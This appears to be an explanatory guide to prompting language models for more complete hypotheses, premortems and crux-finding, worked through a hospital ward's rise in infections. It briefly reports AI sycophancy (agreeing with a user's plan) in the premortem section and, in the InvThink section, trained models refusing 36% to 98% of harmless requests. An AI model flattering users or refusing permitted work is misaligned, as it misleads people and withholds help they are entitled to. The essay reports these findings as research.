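If a model gives one of 5 common explanations 98% of the time, and 40 rarer ones share the remaining 2% equally, each rare explanation has a probability of 0.0005 per sample. Even 1,000 samples would include only about 16 of the rare explanations, and it would take nearly 1,400 samples to have an even chance of seeing a particular one. If the model instead gave all 45 explanations with equal probability, 100 samples would include about 40 of them. So changing which answers are likely works much better than drawing more samples.

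The formula assumes independent samples, so it describes fresh runs better than the HypoSpace tests, in which the model saw its earlier proposals. It is also an upper limit. If the model never gives a particular explanation in response to a prompt, sampling that prompt more will not find it.

### Temperature, sample size and complexity

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Raising it seems an obvious remedy, but on the hard formula puzzles it had no consistent effect:

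| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Three times as many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 14% | 11% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23% | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 50% | 37% |

These recovery figures varied a good deal between runs. Extra samples cannot remove hypotheses that a model has already found, so Gemini's drop to 37% probably reflects that variation. Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude that more randomness and more samples often lead back to the same favoured hypotheses. Random tokens may change only the wording of a hypothesis, and they can also make a valid proposal invalid.

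Very large samples turn up rare answers. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The models often repeated themselves on common forms and topics, but they could write novel poems, and unusual prompts brought their variety close to that of human poets. This fits the bound, since even an improbable answer can appear in a million attempts, but a million explanations of a rise in infections would be too many to read.

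HypoSpace had more success with prompts that set the complexity of the hypothesis. They asked for a formula with no operators (such as "and" or "not"), then one operator, then two, and so on, instead of asking for any valid formula. Recovery rose for four of the seven models, including GPT-4o (from 5% to 14%) and Claude Opus 4 (from 18% to 26%). It fell for GPT-5 (from 39% to 31%), Gemini (from 37% to 28%) and DeepSeek-R1 (from 26% to 6%). No model had found any formula with more than three operators using the ordinary prompt, but when complexity was set, Grok 4 found 17% of them and three other models found 3% each.

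The researchers used the answer key to decide how many samples to draw at each level of complexity, an advantage a real investigator would not have. Complexity may also be the wrong way to divide up explanations for the ward, since weekly testing is a simple explanation that people overlooked for other reasons.

### Prompts that steer away from the usual answers

The main evidence on asking for explanations that are *less likely but relevant* comes from training models, not prompting them. In *Less Likely Brainstorming*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained BART, a small older model, to suggest unlikely events that could fit a story and unlikely readings of brain scans. On the stories, a model trained only on unlikely examples still gave likely answers 42% of the time. Their improved method cut this to 21%, but answers that contradicted the story rose from 23% to 41%, while the less likely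 but possible answers they wanted rose only from 15% to 20%.

Results on the brain scans were somewhat better. A neurologist put 33% of the improved model's suggestions in the middle category of relevance, which the researchers associated with "outside-the-box" ideas, compared with 22% after standard training. Irrelevant suggestions rose from 7% to 10%. These figures are rough because one neurologist did all the ratings. Current models follow instructions far better than BART, but given the contradictions, it seems sensible to add to the prompt that each unlikely explanation must still fit every document.

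Another choice is to *show the model its earlier answers* and tell it not to repeat them. HypoSpace did this throughout, but 29% of GPT-5's proposals on the largest cause puzzles were still repeats. This is still reasonable, since a model can't avoid answers it isn't shown, but someone should remove the duplicates afterwards, including explanations that differ only in wording.

*Dividing the space into categories* makes a model look beyond the hypotheses it usually produces, provided that somebody else chooses the categories. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) collected 150 model-generated solutions to each of several research problems and found that they came from only seven or eight different fields. Asking for solutions from other fields, but leaving the model to choose them, hardly helped. The effective number of fields, which discounts repeats,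 was 2.8 with that request and 2.6 without it. Having the model search for analogies to the problem produced more variety. For the ward, "consider other kinds of cause" is therefore a weaker request than "list causes that involve the laboratory".

Investigators can also *assign viewpoints*, for example by asking one run to answer as a laboratory manager and another as a cleaner. Different roles may still produce the same ideas, so it helps to check what each one adds. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of software faults in heavy vehicles, counts how many of the causes that engineers accepted came from each specialist role, and how many came from that role alone. A role that never finds an accepted cause alone adds expense and little else, although the study's 12 cases are too few to show which roles are useful in general.

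### Asking again when every explanation has failed

*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, August 2026) asked a model for new hypotheses only after the evidence had ruled out all the current ones. In the study, a program tried to learn an invented language by observing which words a speaker used for simple scenes of coloured shapes. It began with 32 possible meanings for each word and crossed out any that conflicted with a scene.

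Two words had meanings that were not on the list. The speaker used NUR when a scene had more objects than the previous one, and GUMO when it had an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles. Once the program had crossed out every listed meaning for a word, it gave a language model the record of scenes and asked for up to five new rules. The program discarded rules that conflicted with any earlier scene. It accepted a remaining rule only if the rule correctly predicted whether the word would appear in each of four new scenes.

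| Source of new rules | NUR solved | GUMO solved | Proposed rules that fitted the earlier scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 67% |
| List written by the researchers | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | – |

The program accepted no wrong meanings in any of these tests, even though nearly nine in ten of Haiku's usable rules were wrong. A poor source of ideas does little harm if something reliable checks them, but an investigator without such a check is more likely to be misled. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

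Small details of the setup mattered a lot. Sonnet's success on NUR went from 30% to 0% to about 90% as Cordella and Cappelli revised the prompt and the code that read the answers. A sentence about abstaining had discouraged proposals, and a length limit had cut Sonnet off while it was still reasoning. If a model proposes no new hypotheses, it is worth ruling out faults like these before concluding that there are none.

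Real evidence is also less reliable than the speaker in this test, and a strict rule for rejecting hypotheses can reject the correct one because of a single bad observation. In another experiment, the researchers randomly added or dropped words. At a rate of 10% per word, the average number of words learned correctly fell from 4.7 to 1.2 out of six, and the program accepted five wrong meanings over 50 runs.

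For the ward, the larger problem is that the program might never ask for new ideas. Poor cleaning fits all six documents, so a program that waited for the evidence to rule it out would never ask about testing. The manager should ask for alternatives whenever the evidence rules out all the current explanations or can't distinguish between them.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts use a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to keep considering alternatives. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst can discard evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

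*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out a flaw in this scoring. Suppose hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so it ranks B (−1) above A (−2), even though four pieces of evidence strongly support A. A likelihood ratio would also count the supporting evidence.

The researchers gave 50 UK intelligence analysts a problem with four possible answers and randomly assigned half of them to use ACH, which they had just been trained in. The ACH group was better at judging which evidence was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent than the other group's. The experiment did not test whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses, because the instructions listed all four. ACH is of little help if the right explanation is not among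 the hypotheses being compared.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, later tested ACH alongside 11 similar techniques, such as structured brainstorming and building a timeline. They removed the conclusions from 988 research papers, accident reports and other expert documents, then asked 15 models for hypotheses. Each model answered once directly and once using techniques it chose from these 12. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

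The effect of the techniques varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 won 12% of its comparisons without them and 21% with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 72% to 57%. The effect also varied by subject. In accident investigations, where the models could offer several explanations, 12 of the 15 models got higher ratings with the techniques. In biomedical research, where they had to settle on one hypothesis, 13 got lower ratings. Many of these differences are small, and the ratings reflect a judge's view of the hypotheses' quality, not whether they included the true cause.

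Some models using the techniques found several good explanations while working through the problem but left them out of the final answer. Zhong and colleagues call this candidate compression. To avoid it, the prompt can require the model to include every explanation from its working in the final list or give a reason for removing it.

A good list can also change how a model interprets the evidence. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave models numbers from an unknown program, such as 2, 16 and 4. Both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit, but there are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only seven powers of two. Three random draws are therefore (50/7)³, or about 364, times as likely to give those numbers if they come from the powers of two. The models, all now old, mostly took no account of this until the researchers led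 them to consider the possible rules. Similarly, if the ward's infections jumped in the same week that weekly testing began, a model is more likely to connect the jump to the testing if testing is already on its list.

ACH also depends on separating what the documents establish from what the analyst assumes. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), Gemini and Copilot got some of their best ratings for analysing alternatives but did poorly at distinguishing facts, assumptions and judgments. A person should check the ratings in the table against the documents.

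### Leaving room for "none of the above"

The true explanation may be missing from the list no matter how good the prompt is. The catch-all entry, "something else", allows for this, but people tend to give it too little probability.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in 1978 that people underestimate causes missing from a list. They used fault trees, diagrams that sort the causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. Some people saw the full diagram and others saw one without several of its main branches. Everyone estimated how often each branch, including "all other problems", would be the cause. Those with the shorter diagram should have added the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems", but they added much less. In one comparison, people attributed about 22% of failures to causes other than the battery, fuel system and engine when those causes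 were a single entry, and about 44% when the diagram listed them separately. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, although they must have known about the missing causes.

Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. People give the parts of a category more total probability than they give the whole. In an earlier experiment that Mandel and colleagues describe, students' forecasts of terrorism by Al Qaeda and by anyone else added up to 2.4 times their forecast of terrorism overall. The intelligence analysts in the 2018 study also showed the effect, with or without ACH. These studies all tested people, but a model's probabilities need the same check.

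Unpacking can also push the total above 100%. Suppose the ward's model starts with the earlier estimates of 50% for poor cleaning, 30% for short staffing and 20% for something else. Someone then asks about three more causes, and the model adds them without lowering the first two:

| Explanation | Model's estimate | Divided by the total of 125% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor cleaning | 50% | 40% |
| Short staffing | 30% | 24% |
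| More testing | 15% | 12% |
| Patients who arrived infected | 15% | 12% |
| Laboratory error | 5% | 4% |
| Something else | 10% | 8% |

The simplest fix is to divide each probability by the total. Mandel and colleagues used a more complex adjustment to make each analyst's probabilities consistent, then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps cut the average error by 61%, far more than ACH did.

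Kyle Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives is another reason to keep the last row. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if the truth is among the theories they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues from history that it often was not. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each developed a theory of heredity without conceiving of later alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about as well. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position with many of their fundamental theories.

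Ruhmkorff defends the reply that a scientific community can think of what each member misses. That reply depends on the members having different ideas. Ten runs of one model are a poor substitute for ten scientists if all ten runs favour the same five explanations. But the causes of hospital infections are much better understood than heredity was in Darwin's day, so the ward needs a smaller reserve than a new science would. The hospital could base the reserve on its own record. If the first list of explanations missed the cause eventually found in four of 20 past investigations, 20% is a reasonable starting point.

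### New explanations for the ward

The manager can give the model categories of explanation based on how infections come to be counted. More infections may have spread on the ward, more patients may have arrived infected, the hospital may have detected a larger share of infections, somebody may have made an error, or the count may have risen by chance. The following prompt uses these categories and the other precautions from this section. Nobody has tested the combination.

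> Recorded infections rose from five in February to eleven in March. List possible explanations under each of these headings: more spread on the ward; more patients arriving infected; more infections detected; errors in the laboratory or records; chance. Include explanations you consider unlikely, as long as they fit every document. Remove an explanation only if a document rules it out, and name that document. For each explanation, suggest a check whose result would differ if another explanation were true. Estimate the probability that the main cause is not on your list.

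A good answer might include:

| Heading | Explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More spread | Cleaning slipped | Records of completed cleaning |
| More spread | Patients shared contaminated equipment | Strain comparison, then swabs of the equipment |
| More arrivals | Patients caught the infection before admission | Dates of first symptoms and of admission |
| More detected | The ward began testing more patients | Number of tests and reasons for testing |
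| Errors | Someone contaminated or mislabelled samples | New samples from the same patients |
| Chance | The underlying risk did not change | Monthly counts for the past two years |

Chance belongs on the list of possible explanations. If 16 infections fell independently into two equally likely months, the second month would get 11 or more about one time in ten. Infections also spread from patient to patient, which makes large swings between months more common than they would be if infections were independent.

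The manager can then show the model this list and ask for explanations that work differently from all those on it. She should stop when several requests in a row bring only rewordings. By then the prompt has stopped producing new ideas, but the list may still be incomplete.

The most useful check is one for which the leading explanations predict different results. Cordella and Cappelli's program chose its test scenes this way. On the ward, the manager could count only patients with symptoms, since those are the ones staff would have tested under the February rules. If there were five in both months, extra testing probably explains the rise. If there were five in February and eleven in March, it does not, and the manager would next ask the laboratory for the strain comparison.

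## Premortems and related prompts

The manager has to choose a remedy as well as explain the rise in infections. Suppose she accepts the theory that cleaning slipped. She plans to have the cleaners do every bathroom and bed area twice a day instead of once, from 1 May to 30 June, and hopes recorded infections will fall back to about five a month. In a premortem, she would assume that this plan has already failed and list the reasons.

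### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise. In an ordinary critique, a leader asks the team what might go wrong. In a premortem the question is what did go wrong, as Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, puts it. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out Klein's procedure in five steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
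3. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally keep back out of politeness or for political reasons.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Two of Klein's examples show what the exercise can bring out. On a team writing algorithms for military planners, a member who had been silent until then said the software would run badly on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. Another team learned that it would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, which nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

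### When a model does it alone

In both examples, someone on the team already knew about the problem. Klein argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their reservations during planning. According to McKinsey Quarterly, team members often hold back to protect their own interests, even when the leader asks for honest criticism. A premortem makes criticism part of the task, so people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

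A model has no colleagues to offend or career to protect, so this benefit has no exact counterpart. The closest problem in models is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training on answers people like. If the manager writes that she is pleased with her plan, a model may praise it. Telling the model that the plan failed makes criticism the helpful answer. This is a plausible reason for a premortem prompt to work, but none of the model experiments described below tested it.

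A model also can't replace the private knowledge of the people in the room. A cleaner may know that the evening shift has no time for a second round, but that fact is in none of the six documents, so ten runs of the model would all miss it. The runs would also repeat many of the same reasons, as happens with hypotheses. A model can, however, write questions for the people who might know. The manager should collect their answers before she shows them the model's list, for the same reason that Klein has people write privately first.

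### More reasons, truer reasons and better plans

Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30%, which comes from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. In that study, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could all be wrong. Collins points out that Klein misdescribes the study when he writes in his article that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

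A premortem can succeed in three ways: by producing more reasons, by producing reasons that really would make the plan fail, or by leading to a better plan or forecast. The 1989 study is evidence only that it can produce more reasons.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closest to measuring the other two. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project, so they knew of serious risks that the original planners had missed.

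Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and were better at finding the risks that the real project had missed. This is encouraging, but 101 people make only about 20 teams, and a panel's opinion of a changed plan doesn't show whether the plan would work.

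Other studies measured confidence in a plan. In one, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five experimental conditions. Students in the premortem group, who imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and these results don't show whether the plan got better.

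*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports four studies with 2,345 people in total. The participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some first imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it had the side effect of leading people to blame more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. The groups did not differ in whether they then did anything to improve their results, such as research.

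### Listing unknowns before stating confidence

A related technique is to list the unknowns before stating a confidence level. *Consider the Unknowns*, a set of instructions for AI agents from Product on Purpose, summarises three studies in which Walters, Fernbach, Fox and Sloman (2017) tested it. In the first, people answered two-choice trivia questions. Those who happened to think about what they didn't know were less overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by less.

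This was only a correlation, so in the other two studies the researchers told some people to list unknowns before stating their confidence. Overconfidence fell substantially, and by more than when people considered why the other answer might be right. The technique lowered confidence mainly where people were overconfident, and not where their confidence was well judged. A prompt that just made people more doubtful would have lowered confidence in both cases.

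The evidence comes from one group of researchers, who tested students and online participants on trivia, and none of it involves models. Product on Purpose acknowledges all this. Its instructions also depart from the studies by having the agent state its confidence, list the unknowns and then revise its confidence. The order may matter, because a 2023 study it cites, by Ferretti and colleagues, found that prompts to reason after making an estimate did little to widen ranges that were too narrow.

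For the ward, it is therefore safer to ask for the gap list before the probability. A model that has just written "I do not know whether testing changed, or whether the patients carried the same strain" may be less likely to give poor cleaning an 80% probability. It helps that the instructions also have the model rate how far each unknown could change the judgement and whether anyone can find it out. If one phone call to the laboratory would settle the question, the manager should make the call instead of adjusting the probability.

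### Do premortems improve a model's forecasts?

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models, all now old, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes the researchers could check by the end of 2024, after the models' training data ended. The premortem prompt told the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely happened, and to explain what led to it. The model then had to do the same for the event definitely not happening before giving its forecast.

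The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

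The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, which could easily be chance. In a second experiment with six models, including the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the premortem with a prompt to imagine different scenarios. The combined prompt scored 0.004 worse than the plain request, which is also not a clear difference. Two other elaborate prompts clearly worsened the score. Asking for step-by-step Bayesian updating worsened it by 0.030, and asking for five candidate answers and a choice between them worsened it by 0.033.

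Premortems make people more doubtful, but the premortem did not have this effect on the models. Their average forecast was 47% with the premortem and 45% with the plain request, and individual forecasts were slightly further from 50% with the premortem. Imagining both outcomes may have prevented a general shift towards "no".

The wording was also a poor fit for some questions. One asked whether an average interest rate would rise within a week, so imagining the world a year later was little help. A premortem prompt should use the plan's real deadline.

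### Listing harms before answering

*InvThink* applies the idea to the safety of a model's answers. The prompt, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, tells the model to list specific ways in which its answer could do harm, explain the consequences of each, write constraints that would prevent them, and then answer within those constraints. The main test used 2,652 harmful requests in finance, law and medicine. Three other models rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. These are averages over three small open models, without any extra training:

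| Prompt | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 3.22 |
| Reason step by step | 3.21 |
| An explicit safety instruction | 2.62 |
| List harms, consequences and constraints first | 2.19 |

Reasoning alone made no difference, and listing specific harms helped more than a general reminder to be safe. But every request in this test was harmful, so a model could do well by refusing everything. Kim and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list harms, and it refused 36% of harmless requests on another test. Adding a penalty for needless refusals only lowered that rate to 32%.

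It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from thinking about failure. The researchers rewrote 23,063 training examples to list positive goals instead of harms, at the same length, then trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones. The two copies were equally safe, but both refused 98% of harmless requests, so the test had little chance of showing an advantage for either. Nobody ran the same comparison with prompts alone.

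Longer lists did not always help. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of lines of reasoning about harm from one to 11, a 32-billion-parameter model was safest with two to five, and a 72-billion-parameter model with five to nine. The researchers suspect that too many considerations start to contradict one another. The scores are for the final answers, so they don't measure how many of the listed harms were real.

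### Reviewing an agent's plan before it acts

Studies of agents give better evidence on plans because researchers can run an agent's plan. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a reviewer that criticises the plan before the agent starts. The reviewer checks the plan against a short list of mistakes from past runs, and the plan is revised if the reviewer finds a serious mistake. If the agent gets stuck, it can also ask for a new plan, which gets the same review.

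To write the list, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of 100 other tasks. They kept the 32 tasks on which it both succeeded and failed, and had a model compare the attempts. Three mistakes remained after merging and pruning: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, continuing to use a tool that doesn't work, and relying on search summaries without reading the pages.

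These are the results with GPT-4.1 on 165 tasks that require web searches and other tools:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 76 |
| Criticism of work already done (either of two methods) | 82 |
| Review before acting, without the list of past mistakes | 83 |
| Review before acting, without new plans along the way | 85 |
| Full method | 96 |

Without the list, reviewing plans in advance was hardly better than criticising finished work. Each method was tried once on each task, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance, but the full method led by more than that. It cost only 18% more than the agent with no review.

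One task shows why knowledge of past failures helps. The agent needed the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed, and it planned to fetch a picture of the site's banner from an archive. The reviewer pointed out that the agent's web tool couldn't retrieve images. The agent then planned to read the archived page's source text instead, which led to a list of the symbols and their meanings. A prompt that only told the reviewer to imagine failure might have produced nothing more specific than a warning that the website may be unavailable.

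The reviewer found serious problems in 74% of plans, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many of those plans would have failed. The result is therefore evidence of better plans, but not of more accurate reasons for failure.

### Simulating each step

Some failures give no signal while a plan is running. In the central example from *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a kitchen robot slices raw chicken, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step works, but the salad is unsafe. In this June 2026 benchmark, models write plans for 100 recipes, and a program runs each plan in a simulated kitchen that tracks contamination, uncooked food and appliances left on.

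Lu and colleagues compared a plain prompt with two others. The *self-criticism* prompt had the model review its finished draft against a checklist and correct it. The *foresight* prompt had the model simulate each step before committing to it, to predict what would change and whether that would create a hazard. A premortem instead starts from an assumed failure and works back to its causes. The table shows how many of the 100 plans contained a hidden failure, and how many contained any failure, including steps the robot could not carry out.

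| Model | Hidden: plain | Hidden: self-criticism | Hidden: foresight | Any: plain | Any: self-criticism | Any: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 | 87 | 65 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 | 89 | 56 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 | 83 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 | 99 | 98 | 74 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

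The paper presents foresight as much the better method, but for the first two models, self-criticism left slightly fewer plans with hidden failures. Foresight's advantage there was that it produced fewer steps the robot could not carry out. The model settings also favored foresight. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort with the foresight prompt and at low effort with the plain one, and Claude used extended thinking only with foresight. DeepSeek's settings did not change, so its drop from 99 faulty plans to 74 is more convincing.

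Both prompts also named hazards that the plain prompt did not mention, such as touching ready-to-eat food with unwashed hands. When the researchers tested parts of the foresight prompt separately on GPT-5.4, asking the model to track what the robot was holding and where things were had no effect on hidden failures (1.13 per plan, against 1.11 with the plain prompt). The hazard questions alone halved them to 0.55, so much of the improvement came from naming the problem, as it did with presence checks.

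Feedback during the task was not a substitute for these questions. When GPT-5.4 was updated on the kitchen after every step, it made almost no impossible moves, but hidden failures rose to nearly two per plan. Similarly, no alarm goes off on the ward if a cleaner skips the second round.

### Common failures and how to prevent them

A model can fill a premortem with generic risks such as "poor communication" and "lack of resources". The prompt should require the model to give, for each reason, the step of the plan that failed and the first sign that anyone could have noticed. Klein lists alertness to early signs of trouble as a benefit of the exercise. The manager can delete any reason that would apply equally well to an unrelated plan, such as repainting the hospital car park. She can also tell the model how the hospital's earlier plans failed, as PreFlect does for agents.

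A premortem starts from a fictional premise, so a model may invent details, such as a disinfectant supplier that went bankrupt in May. Wang and colleagues warn that criticism without guidance can lead to hallucinations. To prevent this, the prompt can forbid made-up events and figures and have the model label each reason as coming from a named document, general knowledge or an assumption.

*Excess pessimism* is a risk because people who explain an imagined outcome tend to find it more likely afterwards. A premortem produces reasons for failure however good the plan is, so a long list is not evidence that the plan will fail. The manager should estimate the chance of success separately, starting from how often similar plans have worked. The prompt should also limit how many serious problems can be reported and allow the answer "none". PreFlect's reviewer may report at most two and can pass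 a plan unchanged.

Finally, a model may list *reasons that change no decision*. A premortem did not lead people to take more action in the studies by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, and most of the research agents that Fei and colleagues examined kept their conclusions after finding a serious flaw. Each reason should therefore lead to a change in the plan, a check before the plan starts or an explicit decision to accept the risk.

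### A premortem for the ward's cleaning plan

The following prompt combines these instructions. It also asks for reasons that would apply even if the staff did everything right, because those expose a wrong diagnosis. It asks about apparent success too, since infections could fall for reasons unrelated to cleaning. No study has tested this combination.

> From 1 May to 30 June, the cleaners will clean every bathroom and bed area twice a day instead of once. The aim is to cut recorded infections from eleven a month to about five. The documents are attached. It is now 1 July. Consider two outcomes separately: (A) recorded infections are still at eleven a month; (B) they have fallen, but the extra cleaning was not the cause. For each outcome, list what happened. Under A, include at least one reason that would apply even if the staff carried out every step perfectly. For each reason, name the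 part of the plan it affects and the earliest sign of it. Label each reason "document" (and name the document), "general knowledge" or "assumption". Do not invent events, people or figures. Then give a change to the plan, a check to make before 1 May, or "accept" with an explanation. Mark at most three reasons as serious, or none if none is. List the people who may know of problems missing from the documents, with one question for each. Finally, rewrite the plan. Do not estimate the probability of failure from this exercise.

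A good answer might include:

| Outcome | What happened | Basis | Earliest sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | More testing had caused the rise, so cleaning could not lower the count (serious) | General knowledge | More tests in March than in February | Check: ask the laboratory for both months' test numbers |
| A | Cleaners often missed the second round (serious) | Document: the cleaning schedule lists planned work only | Gaps in the first week's records | Change: cleaners sign a log after each round |
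| A | The infection spread through shared equipment, which the plan leaves out | Assumption | New cases among patients who shared equipment | Check: ask who cleans the equipment and how often |
| A | A new patient brought in a different strain | Assumption | A strain that the March samples lack | Accept: cleaning cannot prevent this |
| B | March was unusually high, and the count fell by itself (serious) | Document: the infection counts cover only three months | A lower count in April, before the plan began | Check: get April's count and the past two years' figures |

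The questions for staff might be:

- Cleaners: "What would stop you from finishing a second round?"
- Night nurses: "Which areas or items does nobody clean?"
- Laboratory manager: "Did anything about testing change between February and April?"

The rewritten plan might be: "Before 1 May, ask the laboratory how many patients it tested each month and whether the March patients carried the same strain. If more testing explains the rise, cancel the extra cleaning. Otherwise, start on 1 May, have the cleaners log each round, and review the log after a week. Judge the result by the number of infections among patients with symptoms, and report the number of tests alongside it."

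The first row of the table leads back to the change in testing, which the manager reaches this time by asking how perfect cleaning could fail to lower the count. She can check this with one call to the laboratory. Under the original plan, she would have done two months of extra cleaning before she had any reason to call.

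## Comparing repeated runs and estimating what is still unlisted

A single answer rarely includes every assumption behind it. Suppose the manager asks a model twice why infections rose. In the first run, the answer is poor cleaning. In the second, the answer is that poor cleaning is an unlikely cause, because nobody complained about the cleaning in March. The second answer depends on the complaints file being the full log, while the first allows that it may not be. Neither answer includes its assumption, but anyone who compares them can see that they differ on whether the file is complete.

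The question "Is the complaints file the full log for March?" is therefore a crux, a factual question on which a model's runs differ and whose answer could change the conclusion. If the manager had seen only the second run, they would have had no reason to ask it.

### Three ways to find cruxes

Asking a model what its answer will depend on would be cheaper than running it many times. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether this works. They collected cruxes in three ways:

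1. Before the model answers, ask it which factual questions its runs will disagree on.
2. Have it answer once, then extract the facts on which that answer depends.
3. Have it answer many times, then compare every pair of answers and extract the factual questions on which the two take different sides.

The answers were GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts, with written reasoning, of the winners of 59 games in March Madness, the US college basketball tournament. Each team had three scouting reports by different kinds of analyst. The model forecast each game nine times, once for each way of pairing one team's report with the other's. It also named cruxes in advance after reading all six reports for a game, so it had seen everything it would be given in any run.

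The other 15 questions came from the public forecasting site Metaculus. One was whether the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. GPT-5 nano forecast each question 29 or 30 times, with separate web searches each time. A larger model, GPT-5.4, named the cruxes in advance from the question alone.

To compare two answers, a model goes through the factual claims, reasoning steps, unstated assumptions and intermediate conclusions in each. It then turns the differences into neutral yes-or-no questions about the world, such as "Is the file complete?", rather than questions about the answers, such as "Does the first answer assume that the file is complete?" The researchers also compared answers that reached the same conclusion, because two runs can pick the same team to win but disagree about whether it will lose the ball often.

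### Matching cruxes with different wording

Two lists can contain the same crux in different words. The researchers took 25 cruxes from each list and had a small matching model score every pair on whether settling one would settle the other. A program then grouped the cruxes by these scores. The overlap between two lists is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both.

A raw overlap is hard to interpret because a crux that resembles no other is in a group by itself and can't count as shared. To find the overlap expected by chance, Reber and colleagues kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. Suppose four cruxes named in advance (A) and four from comparing runs (C) form the groups AAA, AC, CC and C. Only AC contains both kinds, so the overlap is one group in four, or 25%. After random shuffling, the group of three contains both kinds 6/7 of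 the time, each group of two 4/7, and the group of one never. The expected overlap is therefore (6/7 + 4/7 + 4/7 + 0) / 4 = 50%.

### Cruxes named in advance

The cruxes that models named in advance matched the later disagreements less often than shuffled labels would. In basketball, the overlap was 13.4%, against a shuffled baseline of 39.2%, and 55 of the 59 games fell below their own baselines. On Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, against a shuffled baseline of 70.9%, and 13 of the 15 questions fell below theirs.

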